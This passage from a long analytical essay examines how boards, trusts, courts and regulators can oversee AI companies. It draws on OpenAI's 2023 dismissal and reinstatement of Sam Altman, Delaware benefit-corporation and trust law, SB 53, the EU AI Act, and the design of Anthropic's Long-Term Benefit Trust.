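The strongest evidence against this view would be a board that halted a profitable release and held firm when most of the senior researchers threatened to leave for a competitor that had offered them jobs. If the halt lasted and the company went on training competitive models, its staff would have proved less indispensable than the view implies. A halt that staff and investors already favoured would be weak evidence because the board would not have had to overcome their opposition.

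Board minutes could test the claim about information. If they showed directors regularly rejecting or changing management's safety proposals based on their own inquiries, *E* would be much higher than supporters of the view assume. Few rejections would be harder to interpret, since management might propose only what it expects the board to accept.

Testing the prediction of drift requires a longer record. The prediction would look weaker if companies with mission-minded boards kept making costly safety decisions for years, against the wishes of employees who held shares, while competitors under similar commercial pressure did not. Because founders who care about safety are also more likely to set up such boards, the test would be strongest after the founders had left.

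## The view that rights hold only when an outsider can enforce them

A third group of writers thinks private oversight bodies give way under commercial pressure unless a court, an attorney general or a regulator backs them. These writers think who sits on the board matters less than who can go to court if the board or the company ignores its duties.

### The argument of two former OpenAI directors

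Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the nonprofit board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and both left it after he returned. In May 2024 they defended the dismissal in The Economist and argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, as Business Insider reported. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Time (2024), that without external oversight self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", especially given "immense profit incentives". OpenAI should have been a favourable case for self-regulation, since its directors did not answer to shareholders and had a clear right to dismiss the chief executive.

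In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that serving on the board had shown "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She said that some companies do only as much safety work as fits before a set launch date, when they should wait to launch until they meet a clear safety standard. She asked Congress to make developers disclose their safety tests and incidents, to license outside auditors, to protect employees who report dangers, and to clarify who is liable for harm.

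Toner and McCauley both testified in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. In 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, had rejected the pair's account of events.

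This testimony also supports the view that power lies with whoever has the information. A regulator that relied on the company's own reports would be as poorly informed as the board was, which may be why Toner's proposals emphasize disclosure and audits.

The OpenAI case also exposes a gap in the argument, because even if a judge had confirmed Altman's dismissal, the staff could still have left for Microsoft. A law that applied to every developer would have more effect, because researchers could not escape a safety rule by changing employers. In the yacht example, it would reduce *w*, the value of what they could do elsewhere. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for public rules than for letting courts enforce private rights. However, a country's rules may not bind developers abroad, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's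 benefit*, that competition from Chinese models might lead American developers to rethink their safeguards.

### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the three interests they must consider. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires that the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. According to Open Casebook, Delaware sets no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company.

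The two limits are equal for a company worth $100 million. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% of the shares would cost $20 billion, but plaintiffs need only $2 million worth, or 0.0002% of the company. Before listing, they would have needed the full $20 billion, so Anthropic's stock market listing opened this route to many investors who could not have used it before. OpenAI was unlisted when it restructured in October 2025. Its foundation's 26% stake was then worth about $130 billion, according to lecture slides from the University of Hamburg (2026), so 2% was worth about $10 billion.

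### Why a breach is hard to prove

Winning the case is much harder than qualifying to bring it, because under the *business judgment rule* courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the company's interest. The rule exists because judges are not business experts and see a decision only after it has turned out badly, and because directors would avoid risks worth taking if they had to pay for every honest mistake.

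The law for public benefit corporations defers to directors at least as much. A director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose a launch would be worth 100 to shareholders, cause expected harm of 50 to the people affected, and set back the company's public purpose by 20. A board that weighs all three equally gets 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 and launches. A board that counts the harm and the setback double gets 100 − 100 − 40 = −40 and holds the model back. The law does not set the weights, so both boards have complied. There is also no agreed way to estimate the 50 and the 20. Ortutay points out that public benefit is much harder to measure than profit.

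A plaintiff would do better to challenge how the board reached its decision, for example by showing that directors never saw the test results. A conflict of interest is hard to show, because owning the company's shares does not by itself create one under the balancing duty, even for a director whose whole fortune is in those shares.

Even a successful plaintiff may recover no money. Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the three interests counts as neither if the director has no conflict of interest. The court could still order the company to act differently, but without damages few law firms would have a reason to take the case.

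The duty is more useful to directors who want to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

### Who can enforce a purpose trust

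Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint an "enforcer" for a purpose trust if nobody named in the trust's founding document is serving as one. The state updated these rules in August 2025, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). Under the current text, published by Counsel Stack, a person with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" is not enough. The trust's terms can exclude even these requests and can give one person the sole right to sue.

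This seriously limits a trust meant to benefit humanity, because most people have only that general kind of interest in it. Morley and colleagues write that the shareholder groups able to enforce Anthropic's trust must have held a "sufficient percentage" for a "sufficient period", but they give no figures. The company can also enforce it, but the board would normally decide whether to sue, and the trustees elect most of the board.

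### Charities and their attorney general

State attorneys general who oversee charities can investigate how directors use a charity's assets, ask a court to stop a transaction or remove a director, and sue the trustees of a charitable trust. In the late 1970s, Delaware's attorney general sued the trustees of a fund that the industrialist Alfred I. duPont had left for medical care, with priority for children and elderly people in Delaware. The trustees ran the fund from Florida, as Nonprofit Issues' *Delaware AG may protect Delaware residents in Florida trust case* recounts. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, so no such official oversees it.

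Charity law is better suited to protecting money than to judging whether an AI model is safe. At the Musk trial, David Schizer, a former law school dean and paid witness for Musk, said that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up valuable rights without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Neither argument helps anyone decide whether to release a particular model.

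Private parties can sometimes bring similar claims. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust, but a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Musk owned a competitor, so even a win would have left some doubt about whose interests the lawsuit served.

### A director who cannot get information

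A director who sues for company records has the simplest claim, because the company bears the burden of proof. But directors who did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch could not have demanded its test results. Suing also means a public fight with colleagues whose votes the director needs, and directors who resign or lose their seats generally lose the right to inspect records.

### Can officials do better?

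Critics doubt that officials know enough to supervise AI developers. Toner herself told the Senate that the science of measuring AI risk was "extremely immature" and that experts disagreed wildly about what to expect. Officials who depend on the companies for expertise may also let them shape the rules. Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were trying to shape the rules.

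Supporters can reply that an official need only check whether a company ran the tests it promised, showed the results to its board and told the truth about them, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe. Specialist auditors could do the technical work. This answer works less well for dangers that nobody has designed a test for.

An attorney general with a small staff and many other cases may also settle on weak terms, or relax them later. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to modify the conditions they had obtained in October 2025. But a settlement can create written duties that no court would have found in existing law, and these give officials something more definite to enforce than a general duty to balance interests.

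The objection about politics is harder to answer. An official who can block a model because it is dangerous can also threaten to block it for other reasons, such as punishing a critic or winning better terms for the government. The Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 showed that a government may want things from a developer that have little to do with restraining it. Narrow powers, published reasons and appeals to a court reduce this risk, but they make officials slower and weaker. A legislature therefore has to weigh the risk of political abuse against the risk that officials will fail to stop a dangerous model.

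Some writers would rather repair private oversight. An article in Lawfare argues that companies should do more to protect internal overseers from the profit motive and the chain of command. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argues against relying on either appointed directors or the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation", and calls for corporate governance that better represents humanity. Neither proposal resolves the difficulty that Toner and McCauley raised, because someone must still be able to act if a company abandons its new arrangements.

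### What AI laws require inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. They must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every three months. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this should raise *E*, the chance that the board is informed.

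SB 53 does not require independent directors, a board vote before a release, or anyone with the power to stop one. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its plan. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing every 35 minutes. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over the model itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not prescribe who sits on a developer's board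 or what the board must decide. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code agree to assign oversight of these risks, for example to a board committee.

So neither law helps a board enforce its decisions against its own management. SB 53 mostly holds a company to its published plan, while the Commission can act against a model whatever the board thinks.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different predictions on five questions. The third view would look weaker if private overseers kept a costly safety decision in place for years with no official able to back them, or if companies behaved no differently when officials had strong powers.

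| Question | Formal rights are real power | Power lies with those the company cannot replace | Rights need an outside enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a dismissal last? | Yes, if the company can replace the executive and anyone who leaves in protest | Only if key staff, investors and suppliers accept it | More often if the law also binds the rivals that staff could join |
| Do overseers act? | They seldom need to, because executives anticipate them | Seldom, because they know too little or fear the reaction | Seldom, unless someone can hold them to their duties |
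| Who can withhold what? | The board can withhold jobs, money and access to the model weights | Staff can withhold skill, investors money and suppliers compute | Officials can withhold access to a market |
| Who decides about the model? | The board, on the questions it considers important | Executives and researchers | Executives, within limits that officials enforce |
| Does outside enforcement work? | It helps by confirming who holds which right | It cannot make staff stay or suppliers keep supplying | Yes, if officials have enough information, expertise and independence |

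## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 and why the board lost

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later. The case is the most direct test of whether a board can permanently remove the head of a leading AI developer. It is also unusually well documented, because most of the main participants later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

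### The board before the dismissal

A nonprofit fully controlled OpenAI's commercial company. Earlier departures had left six directors on the nonprofit's board. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to OpenAI (2023), none of these three held shares in the company. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote directors out.

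Investors had a great deal of money in OpenAI but no board seats. Fortune (2023) reported that investors in the commercial company had to sign a statement that the founding charter "always comes first". GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Microsoft had negotiated an effective veto over mergers, a dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. But the board could replace the chief executive without asking Microsoft or anyone else.

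The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a plan to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but it had not yet sent the money, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

### Four votes out of six

Dismissing Altman required four votes on the six-member board. The three outside directors needed one of the insiders, and Sutskever joined them. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his testimony in October 2025, he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He thought it was not feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". With three more directors, a majority would have required five votes, one more than they had.

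The directors who voted to remove Altman could easily have lacked a majority. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever discussed her leaving the board with Altman and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the vote would have been tied at 3–3 and Altman would have stayed.

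Altman had also once promised to step down if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to, according to a New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Brockman took Altman's side in 2023, so this informal promise could not replace a board vote.

The four directors prepared in secret. One of the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the outside directors, because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This fear was reasonable, since Altman had to win back only one of the four to force a tie.

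On Thursday, 16 November, all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that the vote was 4–0.

### From dismissal to return

The directors told Murati that evening, which gave her less than a day to prepare. On Friday she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. The directors immediately published a statement saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving an example.

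They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company and report to Murati. He resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers resigned the same day. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

Altman's house became what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". On Saturday Nadella texted Altman to say he had an idea, and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman. Thrive and other investors pressed for his return. Late that night OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff in a memo that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back (Fortune, 2023).

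Meanwhile, the directors considered merging OpenAI with a competitor, Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told the board about the proposal, under which Anthropic would also take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were more supportive. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

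On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters, where Murati and other executives urged the board to reinstate them and then resign. The board had given Murati a chief executive's authority two days earlier, and she told one director that she planned to use it to bring the two men back herself. While the directors deliberated, Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, partly because he had taken the dangers of AI seriously in the past.

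Nadella then announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues. By Monday morning, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter that called on every director to resign and demanded the return of Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Nearly 500 had signed when Neowin published *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, and more than 700 had signed soon afterwards. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

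Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever signed too, demanding his own resignation, since he was still a director. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The other three directors held out, and someone with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that they were prepared to find out whether the staff would really quit.

They settled on Tuesday. During the negotiations, Altman sent names of possible directors to Nadella and Scott, who rejected some of them, one with "Strong strong no". Altman then proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it too risky to let Summers decide Altman's future. Altman replied that he would accept it: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". OpenAI announced his return that night. By Wednesday,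 22 November, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were leaving the board, and Murati was returning to her old post.

### What the review and the trial added

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. It also found that the directors had hurried, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

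WilmerHale also concluded that worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not prompted the board's decision to remove Altman. Toner had already written that the directors were "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). Sutskever did complain in his memo that Altman had created an environment unsuited to developing AI safely, but the board never tried to halt a model. The case is therefore strong evidence about removing a chief executive but only indirect evidence about stopping a release.

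The review has its own weaknesses. The lawyers reported to two directors whom Altman had proposed, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI released only a summary, and the New Yorker's reporters found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Altman told the reporters he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

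The lawsuit produced much more detail. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said in video testimony there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati testified she was concerned about Altman telling one person one thing and the next the opposite. Altman denied being dishonest. Most of these witnesses had something at stake. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

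### Loyalty to Altman

Personal loyalty to Altman is a good explanation for the first group of staff to revolt. If loyalty drove them, they should have been close to him and should have acted before anyone offered them other jobs. This is roughly what happened on Friday, when Brockman, Pachocki and several others resigned two days before Microsoft's public offer, and many more promised to follow.

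It explains the letter less well. Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, signed first. Sutskever, who had written the case for dismissing him, also signed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. All three wanted to keep OpenAI together, and bringing Altman back looked like the way to do it.

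Altman's side was also campaigning. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Those calls may have prompted some of the seemingly spontaneous loyalty, while the board was telling employees very little.

If staff were loyal to Altman, we would also expect them to have stayed as long as he did. Six months later, Fortune (2024) described the unity of November as a distant memory and reported that several prominent insiders had quit, accusing the company of abandoning its principles. Sutskever left in May 2024. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Murati and the vice president of research, Barret Zoph, resigned on the same day that September. These departures are only modest evidence of how those who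 left had felt in 2023, because people leave companies for many reasons, and Sutskever said he left to pursue a new idea.

### The value of the shares

A second possibility is that staff were protecting their money. If so, we would expect them to revolt as soon as the dismissal threatened the share sale, whatever they thought of Altman. Thrive was going ahead with the sale on the assumption that he would return, and a person with knowledge of the matter said the sale might otherwise be in danger. Other private sales, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, stalled on the Friday of the dismissal. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

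Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although the real amounts must have varied widely.

Sutskever is the main counterexample. According to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), he owned about $4 billion in OpenAI shares when he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that on the day after the dismissal he was not worried about losing them. The researchers who resigned on Friday also took a financial risk, since Microsoft had not yet made its offer.

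Money nevertheless explains the size of the revolt better than loyalty does. An engineer who had barely met Altman had the same financial reason to sign as one of his friends, and an imminent share sale gave everyone the same deadline. Comparing employees with large and small holdings would help to separate the two motives, but 97% of staff signed, so there are few non-signers to compare.

### Microsoft's jobs, computers and licences

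OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, but GeekWire's account of that week describes no threat by Microsoft to cut off access, which suggests that this dependence did not decide the outcome. Microsoft had good reasons not to make such a threat, since it depended on OpenAI too. According to GeekWire's trial coverage, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers and had diverted scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams to OpenAI.

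The job offer mattered more, because it gave hundreds of researchers a single employer with enough computing power for all of them. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI. When asked in court what would have happened if OpenAI had collapsed, Nadella said the technology "all just doesn't disappear". Staff who moved to Microsoft could plausibly have expected to continue much of their work.

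The yacht example shows why such an offer weakens an owner even if nobody accepts it. The owner's share was (240 + *r* − *w*)/2, where *r* is the yacht's earnings under a replacement chef and *w* is the present chef's outside offer. If *r* is 60 and *w* is 40, the owner gets 130. If another employer's offer raises *w* to 100, the owner's share falls to 100, even if the chef stays.

Microsoft also used its position to influence the settlement. People familiar with its thinking said that it would accept Altman's return only if the directors resigned and the governance changed. It then helped choose their replacements. Its veto over mergers may also have limited the board's alternatives, because the directors would probably have needed its consent to combine OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever did not know which practical obstacles Anthropic had raised, so the veto's effect is a guess.

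Microsoft did not start the revolt. It learned of Altman's dismissal minutes beforehand, and the first researchers resigned before it had offered anyone a job. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring Altman's team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Other employers were also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. Salesforce's chief executive, for instance, publicly offered to match its researchers' salaries. Without Microsoft, many employees could still have left, but they would probably have scattered, and the threat to rebuild OpenAI elsewhere would have been much weaker.

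### The missing explanation

The board gave almost no explanation for firing Sam Altman, so OpenAI's staff, its largest investor and the public had almost nothing to weigh against their alarm. If this is why the board lost, people who heard the directors' reasons should have been more willing to support the board.

There is plenty of evidence that the board's silence did damage. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's testimony that he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons. The staff letter complained about the way the board had dismissed Altman. When Shear took over, he promised to hire an independent investigator to look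 into the dismissal, but by then staff were already signing the letter.

The best-informed people did not stay on the board's side. Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and she still wanted him back. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman and knew it better than anyone, changed sides within three days. He told the jury that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Both seem to have accepted many of the criticisms but decided that keeping Altman out would do too much damage.

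A fuller explanation would also have been difficult to defend. Sutskever took several allegations from Murati alone and did not check them with the people involved. He testified that doing so "didn't occur to me". The memo named witnesses the directors could interview, but he knew of nobody who had interviewed them. He said that in hindsight he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. If the directors had published the memo on Friday, Altman could have disputed parts of it by the evening, and employees would have learned that their new chief executive was its main source.

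The board's silence lost it potential supporters, especially among employees who knew nothing of the earlier complaints, but it cannot explain why two of the people who knew most switched sides.

### No successor ready

A board can more easily keep out a chief executive it has dismissed if a replacement is already running the company with the senior staff's support. If the lack of such a replacement explains why the OpenAI board lost, we would expect the board to have lost control through the person it appointed, which is close to what happened.

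The directors had announced that Murati was "exceptionally qualified" and that they expected a seamless transition. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Toner said Murati was watching for "which way the wind would blow" and did not see that "she was the wind", because her own support would make the decision legitimate. Murati did not tell her team how much her complaints had influenced the board. By Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back.

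Shear had none of her standing inside the company. Employees had no reason to follow an outsider appointed on a Sunday night, and by Monday afternoon the investor Vinod Khosla was calling on him to resign.

OpenAI had capable managers. After his return, Altman wrote in a message published by OpenAI that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He may have been partly being polite, but if this was true, the board's problem was that none of these managers would take the job on its terms. The board might have changed that by preparing early. In the yacht example, raising *r* from 60 to 120 restores the owner's share to 130 even after the rival's offer.

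The main objection is that preparation would have put the secret at risk. Murati could not organise support among senior staff without telling them why, and any of them might have told Altman. Still, Murati herself already knew the complaints, so the directors could have asked her for a firm public commitment before they signed anything. If she had refused, they would have learned on Wednesday, rather than Sunday, that they could not rely on her support.

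This looks like the board's most serious mistake because of its consequences. Murati turned against the board and was the first to sign the employees' letter, which left the board without an ally among the executives. The value of employees' shares and Microsoft's offer would have put pressure on any board, but this one had nobody inside the company arguing its case.

### If the board had explained itself and held firm

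After the board removed Altman and Brockman, it had four members. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a 3–1 majority, and they never lost a vote. No shareholder could replace them. Investors were exploring legal action to force them to reverse course, but no court did. The three could have refused to leave for as long as they all agreed, although if one had joined Sutskever, the vote would have been tied at 2–2.

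Some of the employees who signed the letter threatening to leave might have been bluffing. Nobody found out, because, as Altman told the staff afterwards, OpenAI did not lose a single employee. But Microsoft's offer to hire them seems to have been serious, since the legal papers were ready and the cost had been calculated, and competitors were recruiting as well. If even half the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost more than 370 of its 770 people while competing with well-funded rivals.

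The directors seemed willing to accept this. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, remembered her putting it more bluntly. A board that cares about its mission more than its shares is supposed to be able to make this kind of threat. Murati believed the threat and texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

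The threat failed anyway, perhaps because destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work. The same researchers could have continued at Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and, Nadella testified, was responsible to its shareholders. If the board had held firm, the nonprofit would have kept all its legal rights over OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had far fewer people, and the research might have moved to a company over which the board had no authority. A mission-minded board can credibly threaten to ruin its company only if doing so would prevent the harm it fears, and in November 2023 it probably would not have.

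A better-prepared board would have had a real chance. The directors could have spent two weeks checking Sutskever's claims with the witnesses he named, secured Murati's public support, told Nadella the day before, and published two or three examples they could prove. Murati could then have told the staff on Friday that she had raised many of these concerns herself. Nadella, whose main interest was continuity, might have waited to see whether Murati could keep the team together before offering jobs to anyone. The share sale would still have been in doubt, since Thrive was counting on Altman, and the board would have needed to save it or find another buyer.

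Even if an explanation had won over a third of the 747 signatories, about 500 people would still have been threatening to leave. The board would have had to start by persuading Murati and the senior researchers, because others were likely to follow them. Even a well-prepared dismissal might have failed, given how close the insiders were to Altman and how much money depended on the outcome, but it would have been a fairer test of what a board can do.

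### What the directors got for leaving

Altman needed the directors' agreement to return, because only they could reverse their decision and appoint a new board. They used this to bargain and, mainly in exchange for their resignations, obtained an independent review and a board without Altman or Brockman. D'Angelo, one of the four who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. On Sunday there had been talk of putting someone from Microsoft on the new board, but Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat instead.

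| Date | Directors of the nonprofit | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 4 |
| After the settlement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 2 of 3 |
| After 8 March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | 4 of 7 |

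During his 112 days without a board seat, Altman ran the company but had no vote on the review of his own conduct or on who else joined the board. When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous hotline for staff to report problems, and set up a board committee on its mission. These reforms were modest, but they went further than anything the old board had achieved while Altman was a member.

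The settlement did little to preserve the old board's outlook. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his vote. The new directors expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman his seat back. Campbell testified that she worried the newcomers lacked their predecessors' experience in AI safety.

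## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may do on paper

Shareholders had no power to replace the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but the directors still failed to keep him out. Earlier that year, Anthropic had adopted a different arrangement, in which its Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually choose most of the directors without running the company or sitting on its board. Anthropic changed the share structure around the Trust when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

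### The 2023 design

Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for a 2021 funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and for suitable people.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a Delaware purpose trust with five voting trustees. Its purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional, administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

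Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues say are meant to make them face frequent review by their peers. Law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

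The Trust's power over the board comes from its Class T stock, which Anthropic added to its charter at the close of its 2023 funding round. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design and thought a young company often works best with few parties to satisfy. Investors in that round and later ones also received the right to fill a board seat.

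### What the trustees can do themselves

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, neither the Trust nor any trustee may run the company from day to day or set its strategy. In 2023, Anthropic had said only that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The newer wording bars the trustees from giving direct orders on these matters but does not limit the directors they elect, because a board has authority over strategy.

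The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, for example to protect confidential customer information or because the burden of complying would clearly far outweigh the benefit to the Trust. Safety test results would not obviously fall under either exception. The right to request information should make the trustees better informed than most outsiders, although they still have to know what to ask for.

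Anthropic must also tell the Trust in advance about certain major actions, though this does not give the Trust a veto over them. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to hand a powerful model to another company and thought the transfer was reckless, they could advise against it and urge the directors they elected to call a vote. Those directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so they must decide for themselves. If too few of them agreed, the trustees could replace some of them. Four votes out of seven would then be enough to stop the transfer or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would have to do all this before the transfer, and the new directors would need time to learn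 the facts.

### An empty seat and a tied board

By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust was entitled to fill four of them. According to loops, it had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but the fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common stockholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, his sister Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that start-up investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

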